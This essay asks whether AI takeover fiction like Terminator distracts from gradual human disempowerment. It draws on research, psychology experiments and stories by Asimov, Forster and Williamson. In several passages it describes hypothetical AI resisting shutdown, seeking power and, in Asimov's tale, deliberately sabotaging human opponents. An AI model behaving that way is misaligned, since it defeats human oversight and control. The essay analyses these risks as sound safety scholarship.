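# Does Fiction Prepare Us for the Wrong AI Disaster?

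## What the argument claims

Writers imagined machines turning on their makers long before anyone built a computer. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide harms from artificial intelligence (AI), credits novelists and playwrights such as Samuel Butler (1863) and Karel Čapek (1920) with recognising the danger before scientists did. Most films and series about AI going wrong now follow one plot, in which a massive AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) takes the *Terminator* series as the model for this plot.

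Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI take a version of fiction's sudden battle with AI seriously. Some of them also fear a slower disaster without a battle, in which people lose their say over the economy, culture and government because AI does what people used to do. One argument about fiction is that rehearsing the sudden disaster draws preparation away from the slow one. Opponents reply that rehearsing any disaster makes people take danger seriously, and that much of what they then prepare will help in disasters they never pictured. Rehearsal here means anything that takes people through a disaster in advance, such as a novel, film, written scenario or emergency exercise. Preparedness means the plans, money, stocks, laws, skills and attention that people devote to a disaster before it happens.

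### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize control from humans in a short, recognisable event. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, gives the popular version in four steps. AI systems or robots gain advanced autonomy or escape human control, they become hostile, they attack their creators, and humanity dies out or nearly does.

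In the version that researchers discuss, the AI is not hostile. An AI with a badly specified goal might gather resources and resist a shutdown simply because both help it reach that goal, and if it had become far more capable than people, they could not take back control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning in roughly this way. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), most essayists on the subject explicitly reject the robot uprising, and the more careful ones warn of an indifferent AI instead. A viewer of *Terminator* who expects to recognise the enemy by its malice may therefore be badly prepared even for a sudden takeover.

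*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which human influence shrinks without a moment of crisis and without any AI having to plan it. Companies, officials and private people follow their own incentives, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked.

They start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today. These systems do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

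The economy depends on people through the wages they earn and spend. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. When people spend their wages on what they want, firms have a reason to produce it. If AI replaces their labour, money stops going mainly to workers, and firms lose much of that reason. Competition adds to the pressure to rely on AI, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose to one that does not. People who think a machine will soon do a job also have less reason to train for it, which makes the machine more necessary. GDP might grow quickly throughout. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities.

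Culture used to depend on people to carry it. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a successful idea could be. Once AI systems can write, select and spread ideas among themselves, an idea can succeed without benefiting its human followers.

The state is the clearest case. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and fairly cooperative, which has historically given it a reason to educate them and extend their rights. If most of its revenue came from taxing AI profits, it would have little incentive to represent them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which draws its revenue from oil or other outside income and can keep its elites and army loyal by sharing the proceeds. Automating the army and police would weaken another check on the government,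 since human soldiers and police can refuse orders.

People might notice and object, but Kulveit and colleagues answer that changes in one of the three systems drive changes in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the profits on shaping policy and public opinion. The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI and pay its citizens an income, which would replace their lost wages but make them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

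More automation does not in itself amount to disempowerment in the sense used here. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, counts people as disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it. A society could therefore depend heavily on AI without being disempowered, provided it could still change course. The term also does not cover a person who lets a chatbot distort her judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) calls that situational disempowerment, and treats the kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe as more permanent, structural and pervasive.

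Kasirzadeh (2024) drew a similar distinction earlier, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or cripples its prospects beyond recovery. A risk is accumulative when smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. The two differ in their source (one superintelligent system or many ordinary ones) and in how the harm spreads. In her example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and unemployment have worn down trust and institutions. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, and societies that might once have coped fall apart.

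Kasirzadeh's slow disaster ends in a crash, and a director could film the blackout. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe may never produce such a scene.

### Would society sit still for it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a serious objection to both slow accounts, arguing that they treat technology as driving events and society as passive. He reads them as including only feedback that makes matters worse and omitting feedback that slows or reverses a trend. Luddite textile workers, for example, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters have since used strikes and collective bargaining to demand protection from AI. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and will probably adopt it at different speeds, which makes a uniform global slide less likely.

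The objection is more about how likely the slow disaster is than whether its mechanism makes sense. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, and expect AI-equipped security forces to make protest less effective. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of the Luddites was often short-lived, and he uses his historical cases as aids to thought rather than as forecasts. He also allows that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and he does not rule out takeover attempts. Still, if he is right, neglecting the slow danger would do less harm than those who warn of it suppose, because people will resist it even if no plan exists. People resist partly because of what they expect a technology to do to them, and stories can change those expectations.

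### Three links

The case against sudden-takeover stories can be wrong in several places, so it helps to take it apart:

1. Stories fix people's attention on one scenario.
2. Attention steers preparedness: money, laws and planning follow what people have in mind.
3. The resulting preparedness fits the real danger badly.

All three premises have to be true. The argument fails if audiences soon forget the film, if officials set budgets without regard to public fears, or if preparations for a takeover also work well against slow disempowerment.

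As evidence about attention, the prevalence of the *Terminator* plot shows only what audiences see, not what they come to believe. Specialists also lean toward takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues find that discussions of AI as an extinction risk mostly involve either accidents and misuse or AI with goals opposed to ours. Kulveit and colleagues complain that deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most of the research on existential risk from AI. But specialists may concentrate on takeover because they find the reasoning for it persuasive, in which case their focus isn't evidence of films' influence.

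The claim that a story "anchors" people on a scenario is closer to what psychologists call availability. People judge an event likelier when examples of it come easily to mind, an effect that has been tested in the laboratory, and a vivid scenario with actors, a place and a moment of crisis comes to mind easily. Anchoring is the pull of a starting figure, even an arbitrary one, on a later numerical estimate, and a film supplies no figure. Availability by itself predicts only that people who have seen a film about an AI takeover will think one likelier. For them to worry less about other dangers as a result, concern or money has to be limited, so that more for one danger leaves less for the others.

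In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues forcefully that attention steers preparedness. Institutions put visible crises ahead of invisible structural risks, and each emergency uses up funds and analysts until nobody is left whose job is to look further ahead. In his simulation, human institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some standard safeguards. The equations assume this mechanism and model a future in which AI systems allocate resources and select what people see. The simulation therefore shows that the idea is coherent, but it would take historical evidence to show whether a real government ever moved money because of a story.

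The evidence on fit is better developed, though most of it is argument too. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares sudden and gradual loss of control along seven dimensions. The sudden kind involves a single competent AI and a fairly direct chain of events, and Chin's historical parallel is the Chilean coup of 1973. The gradual kind involves many interacting agents and feedback between them. Its parallel is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share indices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour, after traders had spent years handing their work to algorithms. (The parallel is loose, as Chin concedes: nobody lost their autonomy.)

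The two risks therefore call for different remedies. Preventing a sudden takeover mainly requires action during development, for instance halting work as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. That is difficult for gradual loss because the hazard is generally capable AI, which most people want. Much of the work has to happen later, in how society adopts AI and how people without jobs meet their needs. Kasirzadeh similarly argues that decisive risks call for central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and emergency response, while accumulative risks call for many sector regulators who share data and watch for dangerous combinations.

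The two disasters also differ in how easily people would notice them. A takeover would be obvious, at least in its final stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could shrink too subtly for anyone to notice until authority is already gone, so a warning system triggered only by a crisis would miss the change.

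We don't know which danger is coming, so we can't assume that it will be the slow disaster or that fiction "fits the real danger badly." If a sudden takeover is more likely, the films have at least pointed people in roughly the right direction.

### The complaint about present harms

A similar-sounding but better-known complaint is that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI does today, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost privacy. A *Nature* editorial argued this in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that existential-risk talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies and politicians towards the future. The second is that if it does all this, it distracts from present harms. They find no evidence for the claim about investment, and think a simpler explanation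 is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues in reply to the editorial that regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk anyway.

The complaint is that attention to future risks displaces attention to present harms, whereas the argument about fiction is that attention to one possible catastrophe displaces attention to another. Someone who thinks extinction is well worth discussing can therefore accept the argument about fiction without contradiction. Evidence about the complaint also doesn't apply neatly to that argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the distraction question contested, and cites an experiment in which warnings of catastrophe left concern about current harms intact. But participants who still care about biased algorithms may have given no thought to who will influence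 the state when AI funds it. On Kasirzadeh's view the two arguments do overlap, because an accumulative catastrophe is made up of today's harms, so neglecting them now would be one way of failing to prepare for it.

### Growth and transfer

The argument against sudden-takeover stories depends on displacement, the claim that rehearsing one disaster reduces the share of effort that goes to others. Defenders of the stories can accept this and still argue that rehearsal raises the total effort people spend preparing for disasters (growth), or that preparing for one disaster helps with a different one (transfer).

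Jedlička's work lends some support to growth. He thinks the mere expectation of a technological threshold can mobilise people strongly enough to redirect the technology, and a film can spread such an expectation. The early date of Butler's and Čapek's warnings lends less support, because a warning can come early without moving anyone to act. Kasirzadeh offers an example of transfer in the opposite direction. Interest in AI models whose decisions people can follow arose in response to social harms and evolved into mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, which researchers pursue with existential risks in mind.

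A made-up example shows how the three effects combine. Suppose a society devotes 100 units of effort to AI disasters, half to sudden takeover and half to gradual disempowerment. Then a hugely popular film about a robot revolt comes out. Total effort rises to 150 units, but 70% of it now goes to takeover, leaving 45 units for disempowerment instead of 50. Let k be the fraction of takeover effort that also helps against disempowerment. Protection against disempowerment was 50 + 50k before the film and is 45 + 105k afterwards. The film therefore increases that protection only if 55k is more than 5, which means k must exceed 1/11, or about 9%.

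| Illustration | Takeover effort | Slow-danger effort | Protection against the slow danger, k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the film | 50 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 62.5 |
| Effort grows to 150, 70% on takeover | 105 | 45 | 45 | 55.5 | 71.25 |
| Effort stays at 100, 70% on takeover | 70 | 30 | 30 | 37 | 47.5 |
| Effort grows to 150, 90% on takeover | 135 | 15 | 15 | 28.5 | 48.75 |

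The low threshold of 1/11 depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If the film moves effort around without adding any, k would have to exceed 1, meaning that takeover measures would have to work better against the slow danger than measures designed for it. If the film adds 50 units but 90% of the total goes to preventing a takeover, k has to exceed about 0.41. Growth in total effort can also be enough by itself. With 70% going to preventing a takeover, the slow danger gets more effort than it did before the film once the total passes about 167 units, even if takeover measures do nothing against it.

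The example also uses a single value of k, but the real value surely depends on what people build. A rule that humans must approve critical decisions might protect against both dangers, and Kulveit and colleagues propose such rules. A drill for shutting down a rogue system probably does almost nothing for a country whose government no longer needs its taxpayers. For some measures, k could even be negative. Centralised control over AI, the natural defence against a takeover, gives the state more power, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that strengthening the state to solve one problem makes people more dependent on its continued goodwill. With k at −0.1, the film in the example would cut protection against the slow danger from 45 units to 34.5, even though total effort had risen by half.

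## Why stories favour sudden disasters

Film-makers and novelists choose events that will hold an audience, whereas forecasters try to choose the most likely ones. If much of what people hear about the future comes from films and novels, they may overestimate the chance of entertaining futures and find dull ones far-fetched. Several writers on AI have used this difference to explain why the robot revolt is a more familiar idea than gradual disempowerment.

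### Good-story bias

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called this tendency good-story bias. He argues that if what we watch and read shapes our sense of which futures are realistic, we should suspect ourselves of overrating the futures that make good stories, because they feel familiar. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilisation to replace it. He writes that this may be much more probable than a story in which human heroes beat back monsters or robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". He recommends shifting some probability from dramatic possibilities to boring ones, which might also raise the total probability we give to existential risks.

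Bostrom's example of good-story bias is extinction without warning, which is sudden but makes a poor film because nobody gets a chance to fight. The bias therefore favours struggles that last long enough for people to act and end soon enough for an audience to see the result, not simply sudden events. An AI that killed everyone before anybody knew it was dangerous would be about as hard to film as a century of declining human influence. Bostrom also lists a slow danger, "evolution into oblivion", which he thinks may need a coordinated global strategy even more than nuclear weapons do.

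He doesn't claim to have shown that the bias exists. He calls the psychology of risk perception a messy field and its data on biases ambiguous. He cites a study which found the data consistent with people estimating risks rationally, apart from a slight distortion, although many people believe that the public overestimates well-publicised dangers such as plane crashes and murders. He adds that, without further argument, we could conclude little about extinction even from firm evidence about personal risks.

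Bostrom is concerned with how stories affect their audience. The wiki entry *Good-Story Bias* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, applies the term to forecasters, who may shape a prediction to make a good story even though real events aren't arranged that way. In that sense, the bias can affect researchers who write narrative forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, as easily as it affects screenwriters.

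### Treating fiction as evidence

A related mistake is generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating invented events as if they were a sample of real ones. Part of the problem is that stories cannot give probabilities. A forecaster can give one outcome 30%, another 20% and admit ignorance about the rest, but a novelist has to decide what happens, even when the characters don't know. Even a conscientious author therefore gives readers a single, detailed course of events, which people then refer to by a short label such as "Skynet", the military AI in *Terminator*. Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, although psychologists have found that detail can make it feel more probable.

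Films can also influence which questions people ask about AI. Someone might open a discussion by asking whether AI will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*. One bit of evidence doubles the odds on a hypothesis. If the odds on such a specific scenario start at 1 to 2^100, it takes 98 bits of evidence to bring them to 1 to 4, at which point the scenario deserves discussion. Only six more bits bring them to 16 to 1 in favour. Nearly all of the evidence is needed to single out the scenario from the many alternatives, and a person who starts from the film has none of it.

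Deciding that a film's scenario is unrealistic doesn't undo its effect on what people discuss. People who spend an evening agreeing that AI won't be like *The Matrix* have still talked about armies of machines and who would win. They may never have asked what happens to a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

Films may shape what people expect of new technology even when viewers know they are fiction. Fans of *Terminator 2* did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date Skynet becomes self-aware in the film. Yet if you mention a very capable AI, somebody may well ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *Terminator*, using the film as a precedent much as they might use a real war. Similarly, people who have watched the Borg, the cold cyborgs of *Star Trek*, may expect anyone with a brain implant to be cold, though they have never met such a person.

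The point about probabilities is hard to dispute because it follows from what a narrative is. The other two points are psychological claims that rest here on anecdotes about conversations. A reasonable reply to them is that people who read no science fiction often imagine the future as the present with better gadgets, while a reader who knows a hundred incompatible futures is less likely to treat any one of them as a precedent. But this defence requires the stories to differ from one another, since a person who has seen ten robot revolts has not had much practice at imagining alternatives.

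### Christiano's unfilmed catastrophe

The best-known alternative to the film version of AI disaster is AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). The stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, he writes, is a powerful and malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thinks failure will probably look different, and he describes it in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes us better at getting whatever we can measure, so society pursues measurable stand-ins for what people want until humans can no longer steer it. In the second, AI systems that seek influence multiply, because things that try to grow in power and number tend to do so, and they end up in conflict with people. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says he thinks the most likely risk is a world in which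 very few humans understand the most important domains.

Christiano's slow story is faster than it first appears. The journalist Dylan Matthews used the essay for a *Vox* article with a headline that AI disaster would be "creepier" than *Terminator*. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, objected in the comments that Christiano's phrasing misled readers into thinking there were no robot armies in his scenarios. Christiano agreed that Matthews had misread the second part, which he called "more like Terminator". He conceded that the first part was misleading too, because an onlooker might see only a brief period, perhaps about a year, between the loss of control and a robot takeover.

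He had concentrated on the slow part because he thinks people can still do something then. By the time robot armies are killing everyone, the chance to prevent it has long gone. If he is right, the films may get the ending roughly right and still mislead, because most of them start after the years when people could have prevented it. (*Terminator 2*, whose heroes try to stop Skynet from ever existing, is an exception.) Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, he asks what happens if people fail to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require that failure.

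Wei Dai, another commenter, worried that a vivid account of one AI risk can stick in readers' minds until they think it is the main or only one, unless the writer keeps insisting that there are others. This worry applies to every story in this dispute. The other risks he listed included AI persuasion so effective that it drives everyone more or less insane. Matthews's article suggests that he had a point, since a careful journalist read a story about a slow disaster and came away with too little fear of a sudden one. If stories do crowd out other risks, slow stories can do so as well as sudden ones.

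### What a plot needs

The usual disaster plot needs an opponent, a turning point and a chance of victory, but gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, has none of these.

In a story about a gradual disaster, the closest thing to an opponent would be a company that automates its accounts department because its rivals have done so. Neither its managers nor the software would be plotting against anyone. A screenwriter could make the managers greedy, but then the film would be about greed, and audiences would conclude that better managers would solve the problem.

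A turning point is just as hard to find. There may be a year after which voters can no longer change course, but people living through it might not notice, especially if incomes are still rising. The writer also has to fit the change into a time span an audience can follow. A two-hour film can show a night of fighting in some detail, but forty years of tax receipts only as a montage.

Victory is the hardest part of a gradual disaster to dramatise, because the obvious remedies are institutional. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor can try to destroy the research that leads to Skynet. To prevent gradual disempowerment, she would have to campaign for rules on human approval of decisions and for a tax system that keeps governments dependent on their citizens, and keep campaigning after both were adopted.

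All this makes it hard, but not impossible, to tell stories about slow disasters. Thomas Mann's *Buddenbrooks* (1901) follows a merchant family's decline over four generations without a villain, and it has always had readers. Novelists can show a slow process through its effects on a single household. Science fiction writers have tried something similar with machines.

### Three stories about slow dependence

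In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. They came to rely on it gradually, without being conquered, and the people who maintain it each know their own part while no one understands the whole. This is close to the world that Christiano fears. When the music and the bathwater start to go wrong, people complain but then lower their expectations, so no one acts. Even so, Forster ends with a catastrophe in which the Machine stops and everyone who depends on it dies.

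Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about robots whose one directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They follow it so thoroughly that they take over all work, forbid anything risky, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. The hero ends the story with nothing to do but fold his hands. Williamson shows how people could lose their freedom to machines that never turn against them, but he structures the story like an invasion. The robots take over the hero's town within a short time, and the plot has a recognisable opponent and a secret weapon that might destroy it, although the weapon, unusually, fails.

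Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) comes nearest to depicting gradual disempowerment. Four great Machines plan the world's economy, and humans follow their advice because it works. Then small errors appear in production. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making these errors deliberately so that their human opponents lose their positions. They have concluded that humanity is safest under their management. The politician who hears this is horrified, Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful, and the story ends without a resolution. It has no battle or victory, and consists mostly of conversations in offices.

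Two later films fit the argument about plots. In *I, Robot* (2004), which takes its title from the book that contains Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", a central computer also decides that it must rule people to protect them, but this time it sends robots into the streets and a detective destroys it. In *WALL-E* (2008), passengers on a spaceship have let machines carry and feed them for centuries until they can barely walk. The film could have been about that dependence alone, but its makers added an autopilot that refuses to take the ship home, and a captain who gets to his feet and switches it off. Two films don't establish a rule, but both give a slow loss of control an enemy who can be beaten by the end.

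### What experts think people have heard

It is difficult to measure how often people bring up such stories when they discuss AI, but *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) gives some indication. In the summer of 2020, the researchers interviewed 25 academics from computing, the social sciences, the arts and other fields about which stories about AI are common, how far these differ from reality, and which are missing. The most common science fiction example was *The Terminator*, followed by HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and then by general references to Hollywood and films such as *Ex Machina*, *Alien*, *WALL-E* and *I, Robot*. The reported examples do not include Forster's or Williamson's stories, and they include Asimov's only through the film. One interviewee wondered how people would feel about AI if *WALL-E* had been their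 first story about it, but was thinking of the friendly robot rather than the helpless passengers.

The interviewees agreed that stories about AI run to extremes, either miracle cures or menace. They disagreed about how likely superintelligence is, but agreed that talk of it drew attention away from other matters. One arts and humanities scholar said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to discuss, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. Another spoke of a "story crisis", and another pointed to the way AI "gets woven into how our civilisation is run", in factories, farms and postal depots where storytellers seldom go. One interviewee predicted that many of the missing stories would be boring.

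The interviews by Chubb and colleagues support the argument against sudden-takeover stories less than they seem to. The researchers state that they did not study the stories themselves, only what a group of specialists believed about them. The interviewees took the dominance of certain stories for granted, partly because the questions invited them to. The stories they saw as dominant included surveillance, job losses and the power of big technology companies as well as the robot revolt, so fiction has evidently not driven every slower worry out of view. The missing stories they most wanted were about AI's benefits, in areas such as the arts, science and health care, and hardly anyone seems to have asked for fiction about the slow loss of political influence. A few did mention "enfeeblement", in which people become subservient to AI, but as something the public already associates with AI.

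### In defence of the Terminator

Many people who worry about AI takeover dislike the comparison with *Terminator*. In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast that the films had damaged work on AI risk, because robots that hate humanity and come for us with guns are ridiculous. In 2018 the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. The pseudonymous author skluug, who thinks the comparison is fair, cites both remarks in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

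According to skluug, rogue AI is plausible both as a story and as a danger because we may build something more powerful than ourselves, and it may not share our goals. In the *Terminator* films, Skynet doesn't show the hatred that critics object to. It classes all humans as a threat in the first film, and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off. The second motive is close to the takeover that researchers discuss. Eden describes Skynet as malevolent and prefers *2001* and *Ex Machina* as subtler portrayals, but the dialogue that skluug quotes supports skluug's reading. Some other films and stories, including *The Matrix*, do feature machines that despise people.

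skluug accepts that the films leave out superintelligence. Their war is a roughly fair fight, probably because there would be no film if humans stood no chance, and so the honest description of the real risk would be "worse than Terminator". As for the fear of sounding crazy, people find the plot silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it. Campaigners who deny any resemblance, and then describe an AI exterminating humanity, will only confuse their listeners.

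Matthew Yglesias, who had hosted Piper on the podcast, took up the argument in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He concedes that Arnold Schwarzenegger's android gets most of the screen time and has nothing to do with the real concern, the nuclear strike that Skynet launches offscreen. But millions of people have seen the films, and few will read a philosophical book on superintelligence. He also thinks the series captures the politics well. In the second film the heroes destroy a laboratory, but the third reveals that this only delayed Skynet, because armed forces that fear their rivals will not stop the research. People therefore have to solve the technical problem of building a safe system before anyone builds a dangerous one.

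Yglesias would like more such films. If Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel* became a hit film, journalists could use it to explain why Asimov's laws of robotics would not work. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, allow a person to come to harm. Yglesias quotes an explanation that a machine strictly obeying this law would have to step in constantly to prevent the slightest risks. This is roughly the plot of "With Folded Hands", which he doesn't mention.

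The defence works fairly well for sudden takeover but much less well for gradual disempowerment. Yglesias drafts a model conversation in which an AI safety researcher answers "Basically!" when a stranger asks whether the work is like *Terminator*. He recommends this answer partly because it separates the concern from other issues, such as biased algorithms and AI's effects on the labour market. But gradual disempowerment starts in the labour market. A stranger who took the lesson exactly as he intends would know what a takeover is, but would think of unemployment as a separate issue.

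In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people fear an AI takeover because they mistakenly connect intelligence with a drive to dominate, two traits that went together in our evolution as primates. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody gives them one, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals we set. Zador and LeCun suggest that even among animals, the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They say the takeover story distracts from more likely dangers, including AI weapons, lost jobs and rising inequality.

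LeCun and Zador rebut a claim that the more careful defenders don't make. In skluug's account, Skynet needs no instinct to dominate, only a goal and operators who are about to switch it off. LeCun and Zador also present no evidence that anyone neglected inequality because of *Terminator*. They cite Asimov's First Law as a sign that he understood how intelligence can serve the goals we set, but in "The Evitable Conflict" the Machines take charge of humanity by following that law.

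They conclude that even in the worst case the robots will remain under our command. Yglesias and skluug would disagree, but all of them treat whether AI will disobey as the question to settle. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require disobedience, so a debate about whether Skynet is realistic would not address it.

### Does a small probability suffice?

Even if films exaggerate the chance of an AI takeover, the attention they draw to it could still be worthwhile. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can be fatal. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, but their managers overruled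 them. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the rate nearer 1 in 100.

Price asks what level of risk would be tolerable for a technology that might threaten the whole species. He takes commercial aviation as a crude upper bound. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, it has roughly one accident in 10 million flights. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to dismiss the danger. One objection is that such a rule would forbid almost anything, since anyone can invent a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Price replies that we have to rely on experts to screen out invented dangers, and that the probabilities experts claim for AI disaster are far from tiny anyway.

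This is a good reason not to laugh at takeover stories, but it does not favour them over the slow danger, because permanent disempowerment would also be catastrophic and would meet the same low threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover has a 5% chance of happening and gradual disempowerment a 2% chance. Both are at least 200,000 times more likely than one in 10 million, so the rule gives us reason to take both seriously but no way to divide a budget between them. Price acknowledges that time and money are finite.

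His rule also has to start from a list of dangers that somebody has thought of, and good-story bias could do harm by keeping some dangers off that list. An engineer at *Challenger*'s contractor could name the part that might fail. But if a danger is too dull for anyone to picture, people may never ask whether its probability is above the threshold.

Arguments about storytelling cannot show whether fiction has changed how people prepare for AI disasters. *Terminator* has a plot and gradual disempowerment lacks one, but that would be true even if officials ignored films. To show that a story changed anyone's preparations, we would have to compare people who knew it with people who didn't, or find a plan or budget that changed because of it. Yglesias himself isn't sure that public awareness of AI risk matters much. The closest example in this dispute comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whom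 skluug quotes on the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. They came out while a real comet impact on Jupiter was still on people's minds, and Ord says their success coincided with political support for work on the asteroid threat. He was not optimistic about repeating that success with other catastrophic risks.

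## Laboratory experiments on imagined and overlooked events

Comparing people who know a story with people who don't is easiest when the story is very short. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked one group to picture an event or read a sentence about it, given another group something different, and then asked both groups how likely the event is. They assign people to the groups at random, so a clear difference between the groups' answers probably comes from what people pictured or read.

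Much of this work builds on *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), a series of experiments with 877 participants. Tversky and Kahneman found that how easily examples come to mind is generally a fair guide to how common something is, but that other influences on memory cause predictable errors. Their *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) gives an example. Students had one minute to list seven-letter words. On average they thought of 6.4 words ending in "-ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, although every "-ing" word has an "n" in that place. When other students estimated how many of these words four pages of a novel would contain, the median was 13.4 for words ending in "-ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter.

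### Picturing an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll then asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, one of the sport's big end-of-season matches, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record were no different.

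Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Picturing an event is evidently enough to make it seem likelier, and a film does the picturing for its audience. The football result is less helpful to critics of *Terminator*, because it means the effect may not extend even to a closely related question about the same team. One possible reason is that a bowl game is easier to picture than a season's record, which is just a pair of numbers. If so, gradual disempowerment is harder to make seem likely in this way, since its early signs would include figures such as labour's share of national income.

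In similar experiments by other researchers, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them, as Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) recount in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, a chapter first published as a paper in 1985. Later experiments suggest that repeated imagining strengthens the effect, so a plot that people see many times may influence them more.

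Sherman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which homeowners who had imagined watching and enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when a company later offered it. But these homeowners had imagined a pleasure in their own homes, and buying a subscription is very different from a government paying to prevent a shared danger.

Imagination can also correct people's mistakes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, psychologists gave people facts about the risk of infection and had them imagine the consequences. According to MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, this gave people a better sense of the risks. In a companion study, imagining a personal scenario raised the perceived risk of spreading the virus only for older adults. Unlike participants in the first study, people leaving a film about a robot revolt usually don't have the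 facts in front of them.

### When an event is hard to picture

Sherman and colleagues studied what happens when people try and fail to imagine something. They told students about a disease said to be spreading on campus. Some students read that it caused low energy, muscle aches and headaches, which most people have had. Others read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some in each group only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the symptoms.

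Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the vague ones made them think it was less likely. They apparently took the difficulty of picturing the vague symptoms as a sign that they wouldn't get the disease.

This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to warn the public about gradual disempowerment. Asking people to imagine it may not help, because a state that no longer needs its taxpayers is hard to imagine, like an inflamed liver. If the effect carries over, a poor dramatisation of the slow danger could do more harm than a dry report, because it would leave the audience thinking the danger less likely than before.

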